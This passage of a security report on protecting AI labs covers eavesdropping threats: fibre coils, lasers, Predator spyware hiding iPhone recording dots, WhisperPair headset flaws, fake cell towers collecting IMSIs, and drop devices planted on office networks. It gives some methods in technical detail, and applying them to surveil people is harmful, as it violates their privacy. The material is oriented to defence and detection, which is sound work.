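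Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding an Ear in Plain Sight*, ran a standard telecom fibre along the skirting board of a room and played sound at 80 dB from a metre away. They recovered none of the sound but detected every footstep, because the floor carried the shock directly into the cable. An eavesdropper with an ordinary cable may learn that someone is in the room, but not what they say.

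Winding the fibre round a hollow cylinder makes the effect of sound large enough to measure. Sound squeezes the cylinder, shrinking its radius by a tiny fraction, and the fibre shortens by the same fraction. The phase shift grows with the length of fibre, so each turn adds to the signal. An intruder could disguise such a coil as an ordinary fibre box. Zhang and colleagues used one to capture over 80 per cent of the information in speech within two metres. The greatest distance they tested between eavesdropper and victim was about 50 metres.

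An intruder who can plant a coil can also plant a microphone, and Zhang and colleagues concede that their attack is neither the only nor the most powerful one available. But they say the coil contains no electronics, uses no power and sends out no radio signal, so the instruments that find ordinary bugs would miss it. The coil is therefore useful mainly where inspectors search regularly. An inspector who knows about the method can look for fibre boxes that nobody ordered.

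Some coils of fibre are already in place because installers often leave a few loops of spare cable. In *Privacy Concerns of DAS*, Smith, Lythgoe and colleagues (2026) tested straight and coiled fibre at a working geophysical site and recovered speech that a neural network could transcribe. According to a *Science* report, reposted as Slashdot's *Fiber Optic Cables Can Eavesdrop On Nearby Conversations*, the sound came from a loudspeaker, the method worked only with exposed coils up to five metres away, and 20 cm of soil over the cable muddied the speech. Straight cables recorded speech poorly even right beside the speaker. Smith told the magazine that "almost every case" of such sensing could raise a privacy concern. Going by his results, the concern for an office is spare loops of cable in or near a meeting room.

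### Playback, live voices and real spies

| Method | Sound | Position | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser on a cup, Walker and Saxena | Person talking normally, 50 cm from the cup | Laser 3 m away | Under 1% of words on average |
| Laser on a window, Walker and Saxena | Loudspeaker, above 70 dB | Laser 3 m away | 0.08% of words on average |
| Laser on a cup, Walker and Saxena | Loudspeaker on the same table, above 70 dB | Laser 3 m away | 18% on average, 65% for the best listener |
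| Desk lamp, Nassi and colleagues | 75 dB, talker assumed within 50 cm | Telescope 35 m away | "Fair intelligibility" |
| Radar on film, Han and colleagues | Loudspeaker, 75 dB, 50 cm from the film | Radar 1.5 m away | STOI of 0.80 |
| Planted fibre coil, Zhang and colleagues | Speech within 2 m of the coil | Eavesdropper up to about 50 m away | Over 80% of information kept |
| Exposed fibre coil, Smith and colleagues | Loudspeaker within 5 m | End of the cable | Usable automatic transcript |

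The only row with a live talker shows the worst result for the eavesdropper apart from the window. Researchers who use loud playback can point to Zhang and colleagues, who measured human speech at 83.8 dB on average, far above the 40 to 60 dB that Walker and Saxena give for normal conversation. Both can be right, because speech is 24 dB louder about six centimetres from the mouth than at one metre. But an object vibrates in response to the sound that reaches it, and people rarely talk with their mouths that close to one.

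A conference call is different because the remote voices come out of a loudspeaker, often at 75 dB and often on a table with cups on it. A lab that holds confidential research meetings with half the team on speakerphone is creating conditions close to those in which these experiments succeed.

There are few public reports of intelligence services using these methods, and they concern light beams reflected off objects. Buran is one case. Walker and Saxena repeat reports that the CIA used a "laser microphone" to learn that Osama bin Laden was in Abbottabad, and that the United States may have used lasers against Russian embassies, but they present both as things people believe. FCDO Services says hostile states are the typical users of laser eavesdropping and that it is "not unknown" in corporate espionage, but names no case. The work on video, lamps, radar and fibre consists of demonstrations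 by researchers.

### Reading screens and whiteboards

Looking through a window takes less skill than any of these methods. A photograph of a whiteboard captures its equations and diagrams exactly and leaves no trace. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list "observable screens" alongside conversations as channels that can leak an algorithmic insight.

The width of a telescope's lens limits how far away text can be read through it. The smallest detail the telescope can separate is about 1.22 × wavelength × distance / lens diameter, which for green light and a lens 20 cm across is about a third of a millimetre at 100 metres. Letters must be roughly five times that height, or 1.7 mm, to be legible, and the small letters on an office monitor are usually a little larger. Handwriting 4 cm high on a whiteboard would in theory be legible through the same lens from two kilometres. Warm air rising from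 streets and roofs blurs the view at much shorter distances, but a whiteboard can still be readable from several hundred metres, and a monitor from the building opposite.

Turning the screen away from the window does not always help, because other surfaces reflect it. Flat surfaces, such as a glass partition, a framed picture or the window itself at night, are the main concern because they give a full-sized image. The image is dim, since each surface of plain glass reflects only about 4 per cent of the light that strikes it head-on. A curved surface also shrinks the image. A shiny mug with a radius of 4 cm, half a metre from a monitor, reduces a letter 2.5 mm high to about 0.1 mm, which the same telescope could read from only about six metres.

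Mirrored window film helps by day, when it is brighter outside than in. After dark, with the lights on, the effect reverses.

### What stops each method

| Method | Room with no outside wall or window | Heavy curtains | Random noise fed into the glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directional microphone | Stops it | Little effect | Helps |
| Laser on the window pane | Stops it | Little effect | Helps most |
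| Laser or camera on an object inside | Stops it | Stop it | Little effect |
| Telescope on a lamp | Stops it | Stop it | Little effect |
| Reading screens and whiteboards | Stops it | Stop it | No effect |
| Radar | Weakens it | Little effect | Little effect |
| Fibre coil | No effect | No effect | No effect |

An interior room is the simplest answer to most of these, and a lab can choose one for a sensitive meeting without building anything. If a team has to use a room with windows, FCDO Services recommends hanging heavy blinds or curtains, avoiding offices that other buildings overlook, and clearing desks so that a laser has fewer objects to measure. Curtains don't protect against a laser aimed at the window pane itself, because they hang behind the glass.

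Small vibrating devices fixed to a window pane can mask speech by shaking the glass at speech frequencies. They need little power to drown out a voice that moves the glass by less than a nanometre. The noise should be random, because an eavesdropper who recognises a piece of music may be able to subtract the recording. Walker and Saxena suggest a white noise generator in the room and sound-absorbing materials, but they tested neither.

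Radar can pass through curtains and many walls, so it calls for other measures. Metal blocks it, so the shielding that keeps radio signals in also keeps radar out. In an unshielded room, a team can clear away bags, foil and loose paper and turn down the loudspeaker. Headsets are quieter still, but the 2025 survey lists a radar attack that picked up speech from one at up to two metres with no wall in between.

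The defence for fibre is to keep coils away from places where people talk. Building staff can move spare loops out of meeting rooms, remove strands that are no longer in service, and check each fibre box against the installer's records. Zhang and colleagues tried ultrasonic microphone jammers against their coil and found that they made little difference.

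## When do phones, speakers and conferencing systems become microphones?

A phone on the meeting table already contains a good microphone, so an eavesdropper doesn't have to recover speech from objects that barely move, as lasers, radar and fibre coils do. The phone's owner also brought it into the room. It supplies two more of the five things an eavesdropper needs: power, because the owner charges it, and a route out through the mobile network. An attacker who takes control of its software gets a working bug without going near the building.

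Facilities managers add more microphones when they install speakerphones, room-control panels, smart televisions and some security cameras. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues group these with phones, laptops and headsets as one attack route, "surveillance via access to other devices". An attacker with access to such a device can pick up work as it happens, without having to steal any files. In some cases the attacker doesn't need to take over a device either, because the conversation is already being sent out of the building, over a telephone line or to a transcription service.

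### Spyware on a phone

Some companies sell governments software that takes over a phone and monitors its owner. One such product is Predator, from Intellexa and Cytrox. The Record's *Research*, a news story, links Predator to the surveillance of politicians and activists. It also reports that Predator has "zero-click" capabilities, meaning it can infect a phone without the owner opening or tapping anything.

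Avraham and Ke (2026), in *How Predator spyware defeats iOS recording indicators*, analyzed samples of Predator's iPhone version for the security company Jamf. The samples could use the camera, record internet calls and hide the dots that iPhones have shown since 2020, orange while the microphone is on and green while the camera is on. Kaspersky's *Predator vs. iPhone* explains that ordinary apps cannot hide the dots because only the operating system controls them.

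Predator gets around this by intercepting the notice that iOS sends to the program that draws the home screen when a sensor switches on. It redirects the notice to an object that does not exist. Apple's programming language ignores such messages without reporting an error, so the dot never appears. Notices about both sensors pass through the same point, so one interception hides both dots.

Predator's call recorder does not hide the orange dot on its own, so the operator has to turn on the hiding first. An operator who forgets might not reveal much, since the dot is on during a call anyway.

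Switching the phone off may not help either. In January 2022 the security firm ZecOps published a technique called NoReboot, in which malware fakes a shutdown. The screen goes dark and the phone stops responding to touch, but the microphone and camera stay on.

An owner is also unlikely to notice the extra data use. An hour of telephone-quality audio uses less data than a minute of high-definition video at 5 million bits a second. Spyware could save the recording and send it later, so a room that blocks radio signals doesn't protect a meeting if the phone reconnects after its owner leaves.

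The hard part for the attacker is taking over the phone completely, including the core of its operating system, which must happen before Predator's methods can work. Avraham and Ke stress that they found no new way to do this on current versions of iOS. On an up-to-date phone, the attacker needs a flaw that the maker has not yet fixed, which suggests OC4, the grade of many foreign intelligence agencies. A phone that has missed its updates is a much easier target because its flaws are publicly known.

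### Headsets

A wireless headset can be used to eavesdrop even if the phone it belongs to is secure. Researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium found a set of flaws they call WhisperPair in headphones, earbuds and speakers that use Google Fast Pair, a feature for connecting Bluetooth accessories quickly. An accessory should pair with a new device only when its owner has put it into pairing mode. The vulnerable products also pair at other times, so a stranger nearby can connect and listen through the microphone.

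An attacker can use any ordinary Bluetooth device, such as a phone or a laptop, according to the researchers' website, WhisperPair. TechSpot gives the range as roughly 45 to 50 feet (about 15 metres). That would reach a neighbouring office or a table across a café, though walls would shorten the range. Malwarebytes' *WhisperPair exposes Bluetooth earbuds and headphones to tracking and eavesdropping* (2026) lists ten affected brands, including Sony, Jabra, Logitech and Google, and says the attacker can sometimes also track an accessory's location.

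Only an update to the accessory's own software fixes the flaw, so updating the phone offers no protection. ChannelNews' *Security Flaw in Bluetooth Headphones Could Let Hackers Listen In* counts at least 17 affected devices. It reports that Google says it has patched its Pixel Buds, but that other makers' products may stay exposed until their updates arrive. Few people think to update their headphones, and a company may not know which ones its staff use.

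The equipment is cheap and the attacker only needs to get close, so a single capable professional (OC2) could do this. Someone wearing the headset might notice if the sound cut out when the attacker connected, but nobody would be listening if it were lying on a desk. A headset microphone is designed to pick up its wearer, so the attacker would probably hear the wearer's side of a conversation much better than the other.

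Bluetooth devices had similar problems before WhisperPair. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe BlueBorne, a set of eight Bluetooth flaws, disclosed in 2017, that affected 5.3 billion devices. An attacker within radio range could take over a device without pairing with it, and malicious code could spread from one device to the next. The security firm Armis reported that the flaws affected Amazon Echo and Google Home smart speakers.

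### Equipment that stays in the room

A smart speaker normally waits for a wake word, then sends what it hears next to its maker's servers. An attacker who controlled the speaker could change when and where it sends audio. The RAND study mentions smart speakers as devices that network administrators should look for, and smart televisions as possible means of surveillance, but it gives no example of a spy using either against an organisation. Such attacks are technically plausible, but there is little public evidence of them.

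There is a little more evidence about meeting-room controllers, the touch panels that run a room's screens, lights and calls. In 2018 security researchers disclosed flaws in Crestron control systems and touch panels, which were common in hotels and conference rooms, and warned that someone could turn the panels into covert monitoring devices. The RAND study does not say that anyone used the flaws to spy. An attacker would typically need to reach the panel over the network, which is realistic for OC2 if the panel shares a network with guests or is visible from the internet. If the panel kept working normally, people in the room would have little reason to suspect it.

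In March 2021 Verkada, a company that supplies security cameras and stores their footage, reported that attackers had accessed video and images belonging to some of its customers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that the group gained access to hundreds of thousands of cameras, with live feeds, archived video and, in some cases, a way into internal networks. The accounts may differ because Verkada described what the attackers looked at, while Brass-Gershovich and colleagues described what they could have looked at.

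The attackers broke into the supplier, so a customer with well-run systems of its own could still lose its footage and might learn of it only from Verkada. A camera that records no sound can still reveal research. If a camera with a picture 3,840 pixels wide covers an 8-metre stretch of wall, each metre gets 480 pixels, and handwriting 4 cm high is about 19 pixels tall and easy to read. At 1,920 pixels it is about 10 pixels tall and only just legible. Letters 2.5 mm high on a monitor at the same distance would be about one pixel tall even in the sharper picture. Whiteboards are therefore the main concern, and a lab can point its cameras at doors instead.

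### A call from a hotel in Singapore

On 1 March 2024 Margarita Simonyan, head of the Russian state broadcaster RT, published a 38-minute recording of four senior German air force officers discussing how Ukraine might use Taurus cruise missiles. German authorities did not dispute that it was genuine. According to The Kyiv Independent, the officers had used the Webex conferencing service, hosted on the German army's own servers.

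One of the officers was in Singapore for an air show. He had joined by mobile phone or over the hotel's Wi-Fi instead of the required secure line, according to Newsday (2024). Each participant in a conference hears everyone else, so an eavesdropper who taps one unprotected connection can hear the whole meeting. An ordinary phone call into a conference lacks the encryption that the conferencing app can provide. The published accounts don't establish which connection the officer used, so they don't show whether the Russians had to break any encryption.

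Defence Minister Boris Pistorius said that hackers had targeted the hotels during the air show, that this call was a "chance hit" in a broad trawl, and that the army's own systems had not been compromised, according to Reuters' *Germany says Russian intercept was 'operational mistake' of one officer* (2024). He was reporting the first results of an investigation, and a minister would rather report one officer's mistake than a breach of the army's servers. Still, his explanation fits the circumstances, since a trade fair full of military officers is an obvious place to trawl.

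A trawl like this one takes the resources of a state, or OC4. The officers apparently noticed nothing. OSW, a Polish research institute, gives the reported date of the recording as 19 February, 11 days before RT's chief published it. If Russia had kept the recording secret, Germany might never have known about it. AI researchers also travel to conferences and join meetings from hotels, often with no secure line available.

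### When the meeting writes itself down

AI note-taking tools add a different risk because they produce a written record of the meeting and store it with an outside company. In September 2024, one recorded a hospital meeting in Ontario that nobody had meant to record, according to the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025).

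1. A physician left the hospital in June 2023. He had used his personal email address for a regular online meeting of liver specialists, against hospital policy, and the organiser did not remove him from the invitation.
2. In September 2024 he installed Otter.ai, a transcription service, on his own device. The service could read his personal calendar, which still contained the meeting link.
3. On 23 September the service joined the meeting and recorded it. The doctors discussed seven patients, including their names, diagnoses and treatment.
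4. Afterwards the service emailed a summary and access to the transcript to the participants, which is how the hospital found out.

Scassa notes in *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach* that the physician never attended the meeting, but his AI agent did. Nobody had attacked the hospital, but an outsider who stole a former employee's calendar password could get into a meeting the same way, and one who stole the password to a transcription account could read every transcript stored there. RAND's experts rated exposed passwords as a feasible route even for amateurs (OC1).

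An eavesdropper who steals a transcript does not have to be listening at the right moment. An hour of transcribed meetings yields about 54,000 characters, so a team that transcribes 500 hours a year accumulates about 27 megabytes of text, which a thief can search for a project's name in seconds. A bug in the meeting room would produce 500 hours of audio that a person or software would have to process first.

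Getting every copy deleted is also hard. The hospital asked 65 people to delete the email, and 53 confirmed that they had deleted it or never received it. The other 12 appeared to have left the hospital. The hospital told the physician to ask Otter.ai to delete the recording, but he did not reply. The regulator said the hospital should have asked Otter.ai directly.

The hospital then blocked such tools on its own network. The block would probably not have prevented this incident, because the physician and his device were elsewhere. The regulator recommended a compulsory online lobby, where the host admits each participant by hand. This would have given the host a chance to refuse the tool. But in a lobby the host sees only tools that join as participants. Some note-taking tools record the sound on an attendee's computer, so the other participants see nothing unusual.

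An AI lab can avoid sending speech to an outside company by transcribing meetings on its own servers, though it would then have to guard the transcripts as closely as its research code. At ISL4, the RAND study bans coding assistants that send data to outside companies, and a cloud note-taker also sends them speech.

### Who could use each route

The grades below are estimates based on RAND's definitions of attackers. They are not scores from its experts.

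| Route | Access the attacker needs | Lowest likely grade | Would the victim notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spyware on an up-to-date phone | An unfixed flaw in the phone's software | OC4 | Unlikely, since spyware can hide the recording dots |
| Headset with the WhisperPair flaw | To be within about 15 metres | OC2 | Perhaps, if the sound cuts out |
| Room controller | A network connection to the panel | OC2 | Unlikely |
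| Camera system run by a supplier | A way into the supplier's systems | OC2 or OC3 | Usually only if the supplier reports it |
| Call joined from a hotel | Control of the hotel's or phone company's network | OC4 for a broad trawl | No |
| Transcription account | A stolen password or an old invitation | OC1 | Only if the service sends an alert |

### Do mute buttons work?

Most mute buttons don't protect against a compromised device. The button in a meeting app stops the app from sending sound to the other participants. It doesn't necessarily switch off the microphone, and other software on the same computer may still be able to use it. Spyware with full control of the computer can record whether or not the user is muted.

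A physical mute button protects against compromised software only if it cuts the microphone's circuit. Many buttons on speakerphones and headsets instead signal the device's software to stop passing on sound and turn on a red light. An attacker who has replaced that software can leave the light on and keep recording, much as Predator keeps the iPhone's indicator dots off. The two kinds of button can look identical, so a buyer needs the maker's documentation or a laboratory test to tell them apart.

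The simplest way to stop mains-powered equipment with no battery from listening is to unplug it. A lab can wire its speakerphones and screens to one switched socket and turn it off before a sensitive discussion. A sliding cover over a camera lens also works whatever the software does, but it doesn't block sound.

### Hardened phones and managed devices

Apple's Lockdown Mode turns off some iPhone features that attackers have used to break in, such as most types of message attachment. This makes infection, the expensive step for a spy, harder. It can't be relied on to stop spyware that already controls the operating system, and it doesn't repair a faulty headset. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call for hardened modes like this at ISL4, on any mobile device that staff use in connection with research insights.

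*Mobile device management*, which appears at ISL2, is software that lets a company centrally enforce settings on phones, tablets and laptops. It can require encryption, erase a lost device and require current updates, which close off attacks that rely on old flaws. But the software depends on what the phone's operating system reports, and spyware that has altered the operating system could falsify the report.

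The study also recommends that, at ISL3, some high-sensitivity devices be taken out of use for deep inspection of their built-in software and, if necessary, their physical parts. This inspection has a better chance of finding spyware that hides from the phone's owner, though it can't undo what the phone has already recorded. Jamf's list of signs of such spyware includes a camera or microphone running with no dot on the screen, and unfamiliar code inside the iPhone's system processes.

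### Leaving devices at the door

A phone left outside the room cannot record the meeting, whatever software is on it. At ISL4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues require staff to leave personal phones, laptops, watches and other unapproved electronics in secure storage before entering certain research areas, with physical screening to enforce the rule.

At ISL3 the rule on personal devices is weaker. It bars them from connecting to research systems but not from the room, so a researcher could obey it and still put an infected private phone on the meeting table. This partly fits the purpose of ISL3, which is to stop OC3 attackers, most of whom could not infect an up-to-date phone. But private phones often miss updates, and an OC2 attacker can exploit a headset. A box for devices outside the meeting room costs almost nothing, so a lab at ISL3 has little reason to wait for the higher level before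 using one for its most sensitive meetings.

The ISL4 rule still allows some microphones inside, because it permits company-managed devices. A company laptop has a microphone and a camera, and ISL4 is meant to protect against attackers who may be able to take over a managed laptop. For the few conversations that matter most, staff should leave managed devices outside too, or use computers built without microphones.

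Phones left on a shelf just outside a thin door may still be within earshot, so the lockers should be down the corridor. Some people need Bluetooth hearing aids or medical sensors that report to a phone, and a lab has to agree on exceptions with them in advance and check each device.

The rule also has to cover devices brought in after the room is cleared. The RAND study recommends continuous scans at ISL4 for unregistered devices such as smart speakers and cameras, which staff must then register or remove. A scan of the office network will not find a device that uses its own mobile connection, or one that records without transmitting.

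Remote participants are the largest gap. If one person joins from home with a phone on the desk and a smart speaker on the shelf, keeping phones out of the meeting room at headquarters makes little difference. RAND's ISL4 allows remote access to research insights only from approved fixed locations, and ISL5 allows none. A lab that cannot go that far can still hold its most sensitive discussions entirely in person.

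## What can a fake cell tower near a site collect?

A phone in a locker down the corridor can't record a meeting, but it keeps exchanging signals with the mobile network unless its owner has switched it off. Someone outside the building can use an *IMSI catcher*, a device that poses as a cell tower, to identify or locate nearby phones or intercept their communications. The IMSI (international mobile subscriber identity) is a permanent number on the SIM card that phone companies use to recognise their customers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, reports that police, spies and scammers all use these devices (EFF, 2026). Manufacturers won't explain how their products work, so most public knowledge comes from experiments and arrests.

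### Why a phone accepts a false tower

Cell towers constantly broadcast which network they belong to, and a phone generally selects towers with strong signals and certain frequencies. Tucker, Bennett and colleagues explain in *Detecting IMSI-Catchers by Characterizing Identity Exposing Messages in Cellular Traffic* (2025) that a fake tower can get phones to connect by being closer or having a stronger signal than the real towers, or by jamming them.

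In second-generation (2G) networks, which date from the early 1990s, the phone has to prove its identity but the network does not. The SIM card and the phone company share a secret key. The network sends a random number, the SIM combines it with the key, and the phone sends back the result for the company to check. A fake tower can send any number and accept any result. The network also chooses the encryption, so a fake tower can tell the phone not to encrypt.

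Since 3G, the network's challenge has included a code that only a holder of the key could compute, so the SIM can detect an impostor. But the phone company has to know which customer is connecting before it can look up the right key. The phone therefore identifies itself before either side has proved who it is.

Networks limit this exposure by giving each phone a temporary number that lasts several hours. A tower that doesn't recognise this number may request the permanent one, the IMSI, and the phone has no way to check whether the request is genuine. Tucker and colleagues found 53 kinds of message, from 2G to the first form of 5G, that can make a phone reveal its IMSI. The fake tower can then reject the phone, which reconnects to the real network after a short loss of service.

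### Presence, movement and content

A fake tower might identify nearby phones, follow a phone over time, or read its calls or messages. Identifying nearby phones is the easiest of the three. Kim and colleagues (2026) examined a $50,000 device sold to police and intelligence agencies in *Devilray*, which they call the first academic analysis of a commercial product. The device collects IMSIs by default. Its operator can then choose a phone to locate, or force phones onto 2G and send them false text messages.

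An IMSI does not include a name. A state may be able to get the name from the phone company, lawfully or by hacking it. Other attackers can tell staff from passers-by because staff phones appear repeatedly. Suppose a lab has 300 staff who each come in on 80 per cent of days, and 40,000 other people each pass through the area on 5 per cent of days. An attacker who recorded every phone would collect about 2,240 IMSIs a day, mostly from passers-by. Keeping only the IMSIs that appeared on at least three days out of five would leave about 283 staff and 46 other people. People who live or work next door would be harder to filter out.

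The operator can track a phone by making it respond and measuring the strength and delay of its signal. Radio waves travel 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so each extra millionth in the round trip means the phone is another 150 metres away. The operator can also collect IMSIs in several places. An IMSI that appears at a lab by day and outside one house at night is easy to link to a person, and one that appears at both the research office and the data centre may belong to someone with unusual access.

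Some of this can be collected without a fake tower. *Pretty Good Phone Privacy* (2020) describes recordings of the messages that real towers broadcast to alert phones to incoming traffic. Of 588,921 messages, 6.6 per cent contained an IMSI, with 11,873 different IMSIs in total. A detector can't find a listener who only receives, but the listener has to wait for a tower to send a message to the right phone.

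Reading content is much harder on modern networks because a fake tower doesn't have the customer's key, so it can't set up an encrypted connection that it can read. The attacker usually has to force the phone back to 2G.

| Network | Does the network prove itself? | Can a fake tower get the IMSI? | Can it read ordinary calls and texts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2G | No | Yes | Yes, by turning encryption off |
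| 3G and 4G | Yes | Yes, before the proof | Not directly, but it may force the phone onto 2G |
| 5G that relies on 4G for control | Yes | Yes, as in 4G | As in 4G |
| Standalone 5G | Yes | Not if the company conceals it | Only after a forced fallback |

With standalone 5G, a phone can encrypt its IMSI with the phone company's public key before sending it, so that only the company can decrypt it. Tucker and colleagues cite research showing that an attacker who has already linked an identifier to one person can still test whether that person is nearby. They also note that 5G includes measures against forcing phones onto older networks, but that an attacker who gets past them can collect the IMSI there.

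EFF says US operators have shut down nearly all their 2G service, but a phone that still accepts 2G remains vulnerable because a fake tower supplies its own 2G signal. Turning off 2G in the phone's settings, where the phone allows it, stops a fake tower from using 2G to intercept ordinary calls and texts. A 4G fake tower can still collect the IMSI.

### Signals near government buildings

From January to November 2017, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ran sensors around Washington. In a letter to Senator Ron Wyden on 22 May 2018, DHS (2018) reported detecting activity that appeared consistent with IMSI catchers, including near the White House. The department had not confirmed what the signals were or who was responsible, but it understood that other agencies had traced some of them to legitimate cell towers. DHS's earlier *Response to Senator Ron Wyden's November 17 2017 Letter*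 (2018), from March, mentions similar activity outside the capital region and says the department knew of no current DHS capability to detect IMSI catchers.

The Philippine cases are stronger because investigators seized equipment. On 20 February 2025 the National Bureau of Investigation (NBI) arrested two Chinese nationals and three Filipinos. Vehicles carrying IMSI catchers had frequented the presidential palace and the headquarters of the armed forces and police, according to Inquirer's *NBI agents nab 2 more Chinese ‘spies,’ 3 Pinoys* (2025). *NBI nabs Chinese with surveillance equipment near Comelec office* (Pulta, 2025) reports that on 29 April agents arrested another man near the election commission, with a device behind the back seat of his car. An NBI spokesman told a Senate inquiry that this device had collected more than 5,000 subscriber identities and had a range of 500 metres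 to three kilometres, according to Palawan Daily News.

That range is the investigators' claim. The commercial device that Oh and colleagues tested reached only 2 to 10 metres without an external amplifier, so an attacker in the street would need more than the basic unit.

The espionage charge rests largely on where the cars went, and these accounts include no public verdict. Fraudsters use the same equipment in the same crowded districts. The NBI later caught a man using an IMSI catcher for phishing, according to Cebu Daily News' *NBI warns public of scams using IMSI catchers*.

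A Turkish case from May 2025 shows how hard it is to tell spying from fraud. Turkish intelligence arrested seven people with fake towers in their vehicles. Soylu reported in Middle East Eye that they had eavesdropped on Uyghurs and Turkish officials. But in Daily Sabah's *Turkish intel busts cyber espionage ring stealing personal data* (2025), security sources described a scheme to steal personal and financial data for phishing. Commsrisk's *7 Arrests and 3 Fake Base Stations Seized in Istanbul* warns that many reports of the case contradicted one another.

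The newest case was a fraud in Hungary. In July 2026 a mobile operator noticed faults moving around its network, and customers began to receive texts about traffic offences that appeared to come from the police. The operator recorded 88,235 events linked to the false tower in ten days, though one phone could cause several. Nine people lost a total of about 4.8 million forints, according to 444's *Egy kínai férfi mozgó autóból küldözhetett adathalász sms-eket Magyarországon* (2026). A lab that found a fake tower nearby would therefore have to consider whether criminals or local police were running it before concluding that a foreign state was watching the lab.

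### How well does detection work?

The Hungarian operator reported the problem on 17 July, and police stopped the car five days later. Origo's *Itt vannak a részletek, így dolgozott az autós SMS-csaló!* (2026) describes how mobile units and measuring stations followed the signal through Budapest and down a motorway to Pécs. Tucker and colleagues had doubted that detection schemes that need operators' cooperation would be adopted, but in this case an operator started the investigation. Sending texts on a large scale for days made the fraudster easier to find. Someone who wanted only a list of phones outside one building would disturb the network much less.

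A site can also run its own detector. Older methods look for signs that often accompany a fake tower, such as an unfamiliar transmitter or weak encryption. These methods produce false alarms because phone companies bring in temporary towers for big events and sometimes misconfigure permanent ones. Tucker and colleagues instead measured how often phones are told to reveal their identities, since an IMSI catcher has to make many phones do this. In more than 400 hours of recordings in the United States and Europe, fewer than 3 per cent of 4G connections typically contained a message that would make a phone reveal its identity. The share changed little at a football match with over 90,000 spectators.

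They then sat for two hours in a coffee shop opposite a courthouse where a prominent public figure was due to appear. The median rate was 29 per cent, with spikes around the time the person arrived. On a later visit, with no event, it was 1.3 per cent. Most of the older methods they checked would have found nothing suspicious. The team reported the result to national law enforcement, which didn't confirm it. The measurement is strong evidence that something unusual happened on that frequency, and an IMSI catcher is the best available explanation, though it isn't certain.

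EFF's Rayhunter is a cheaper tool that anyone can install on certain mobile hotspots to check their exchanges with nearby towers for suspicious behaviour. By September 2025 volunteers had taken it to dozens of US protests without finding a fake tower, though EFF has some confidence in detections in Chicago, New York and a cruise port in the Turks and Caicos Islands. One of its tests raises false alarms in countries that still run 2G networks. *Cell Site Simulators at the DNC* (Bae, 2025) reported signs of a fake tower in recordings from the 2024 Democratic convention. The signs appeared only when EFF reanalysed the recordings with newer methods, and Bae works for Cape, a company that helped EFF improve Rayhunter.

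EFF says Rayhunter caught every attack by a commercial device in a test. Oh and colleagues found that it also detected their commercial device but missed a variation they built themselves. They tested seven detectors, including the method of Tucker and colleagues, and found gaps in all of them. Together, the seven detected every variation in the test, but an alarm that sounded whenever any one of them did would also repeat all their false alarms.

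One of the detectors uses machine learning. After retraining, part of it caught 63 per cent of a new group of attacks, up from 27 per cent, but its false alarms rose from 4.7 to 8.8 per cent of normal samples. At that rate, a guard who checked one sample an hour would get about two false alarms a day, perhaps for years before a real attack. A lab would do better to record what is normal around its site for several weeks and investigate large departures from it, with its mobile operator's help.

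Even a good detector can miss a relay that passes messages between a phone and a real tower without holding any keys. *Watching your call* (2023) describes one that two detection apps on the phone missed. Such a relay can't decrypt the messages, but the timing and amount of traffic may still show when someone is on a call.

### What encrypted apps leave exposed

If two researchers talk over an end-to-end encrypted app, a fake tower gets nothing readable, even on 2G. Ordinary calls and texts lack this protection.

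The attacker can still learn who works at the site, when, and with whom. Two phones that keep arriving together may belong to teammates or a couple. An IMSI also shows the country and company that issued the SIM, so a group of foreign SIMs may point to a visiting delegation. A rise in the number of phones at night may mean a lab is close to a deadline. The list is most useful for choosing whom to recruit or whose phone to infect with spyware.

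A spy may learn little that is new from an IMSI catcher near a research office in a city. Many researchers name their employer online, and EFF points out that the police have easier ways to identify a crowd, such as number-plate readers, face recognition and location data from brokers. A foreign spy could use some of these too. The spy would learn more at a data centre or an unannounced project whose staff are not publicly known. Tucker and colleagues put the cost of a homemade device at as little as $1,000, so a skilled individual (OC2) could probably collect identities at close range. Following selected people across a city for weeks is more likely to be the work of OC3 or OC4.

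Text messages also matter because many services send login codes by text. German agencies warned in February 2026 that attackers posing as Signal's support staff were asking politicians, soldiers and journalists for these codes or their PINs. With these, an attacker could take over the account and receive new messages, but not read old ones, according to The Hacker News' *German Agencies Warn of Signal Phishing Targeting Politicians, Military, Journalists* (2026). Signal's Registration Lock makes this harder by requiring a PIN to register the number on another device, as long as the owner never shares the PIN.

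An attacker may be able to get someone's login codes without going near the site. In November 2026 the security company Enea described a state-level group that had intercepted calls and texts, mainly of subscribers in Taiwan, from inside hacked Asian phone companies. Infosecurity Magazine's *Hacked Asian Telcos Used to Intercept Taiwanese Calls and Texts* reports that some targets' login codes arrived moments after interception began. A lab can remove this weakness by using authentication apps or hardware keys instead of texted codes.

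Phones can also be located from afar, through the system that phone companies use to exchange signals. Researchers saw a surge in location requests sent through this system when the US-Israeli air campaign against Iran began in February 2026. The requests appeared to target networks that US personnel sometimes use, but a US official disputed that such data had mattered to Iran's targeting, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran apparently tried to track US military personnel via phones*.

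Airplane mode stops a phone from answering a fake tower or a remote request over the mobile network. To hide who works at a sensitive site, staff would have to switch it on well before they arrive, since a fake tower can also stand on the approach road. The phone company's records would still show those phones dropping off the network near the same place every morning, so leaving them at home is safer.

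## What can a small device planted on the network do?

A drop device on a building's own network can lead an attacker to the files staff are working on, while a fake cell tower reveals little more than who is in the building if the staff use encrypted apps.

Most organisations put a firewall between their internal network and the internet. It blocks most connections that start outside, but computers behind it often accept connections from one another with far fewer checks. A drop device is already behind the firewall. It gets a network address like any office computer and can contact file stores and servers directly, even if its operator is in another country.

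Many of these devices contain a mobile modem like the one in a phone, which sends stolen data straight to a cell tower without passing through the firewall. In its account of an attack on an Indonesian bank, American Banker points out that without the modem the intruders would have needed the bank's own network for remote access, where the bank could have logged or blocked the traffic. At 10 million bits a second, a modem could send 50,000 lines of training code in under two seconds and the weights of a trillion-parameter model in about nine days.

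### Bank robbery by courier

Kaspersky's *DarkVishnya* describes a series of thefts from at least eight banks in Eastern Europe, which the company investigated in 2017 and 2018. In each case someone had connected an unknown device to the bank's network at the head office or a regional office, sometimes in another country. The intruder entered the building posing as a courier or job seeker and plugged the device into a network socket, for instance in a meeting room, where conference tables with built-in sockets were convenient.

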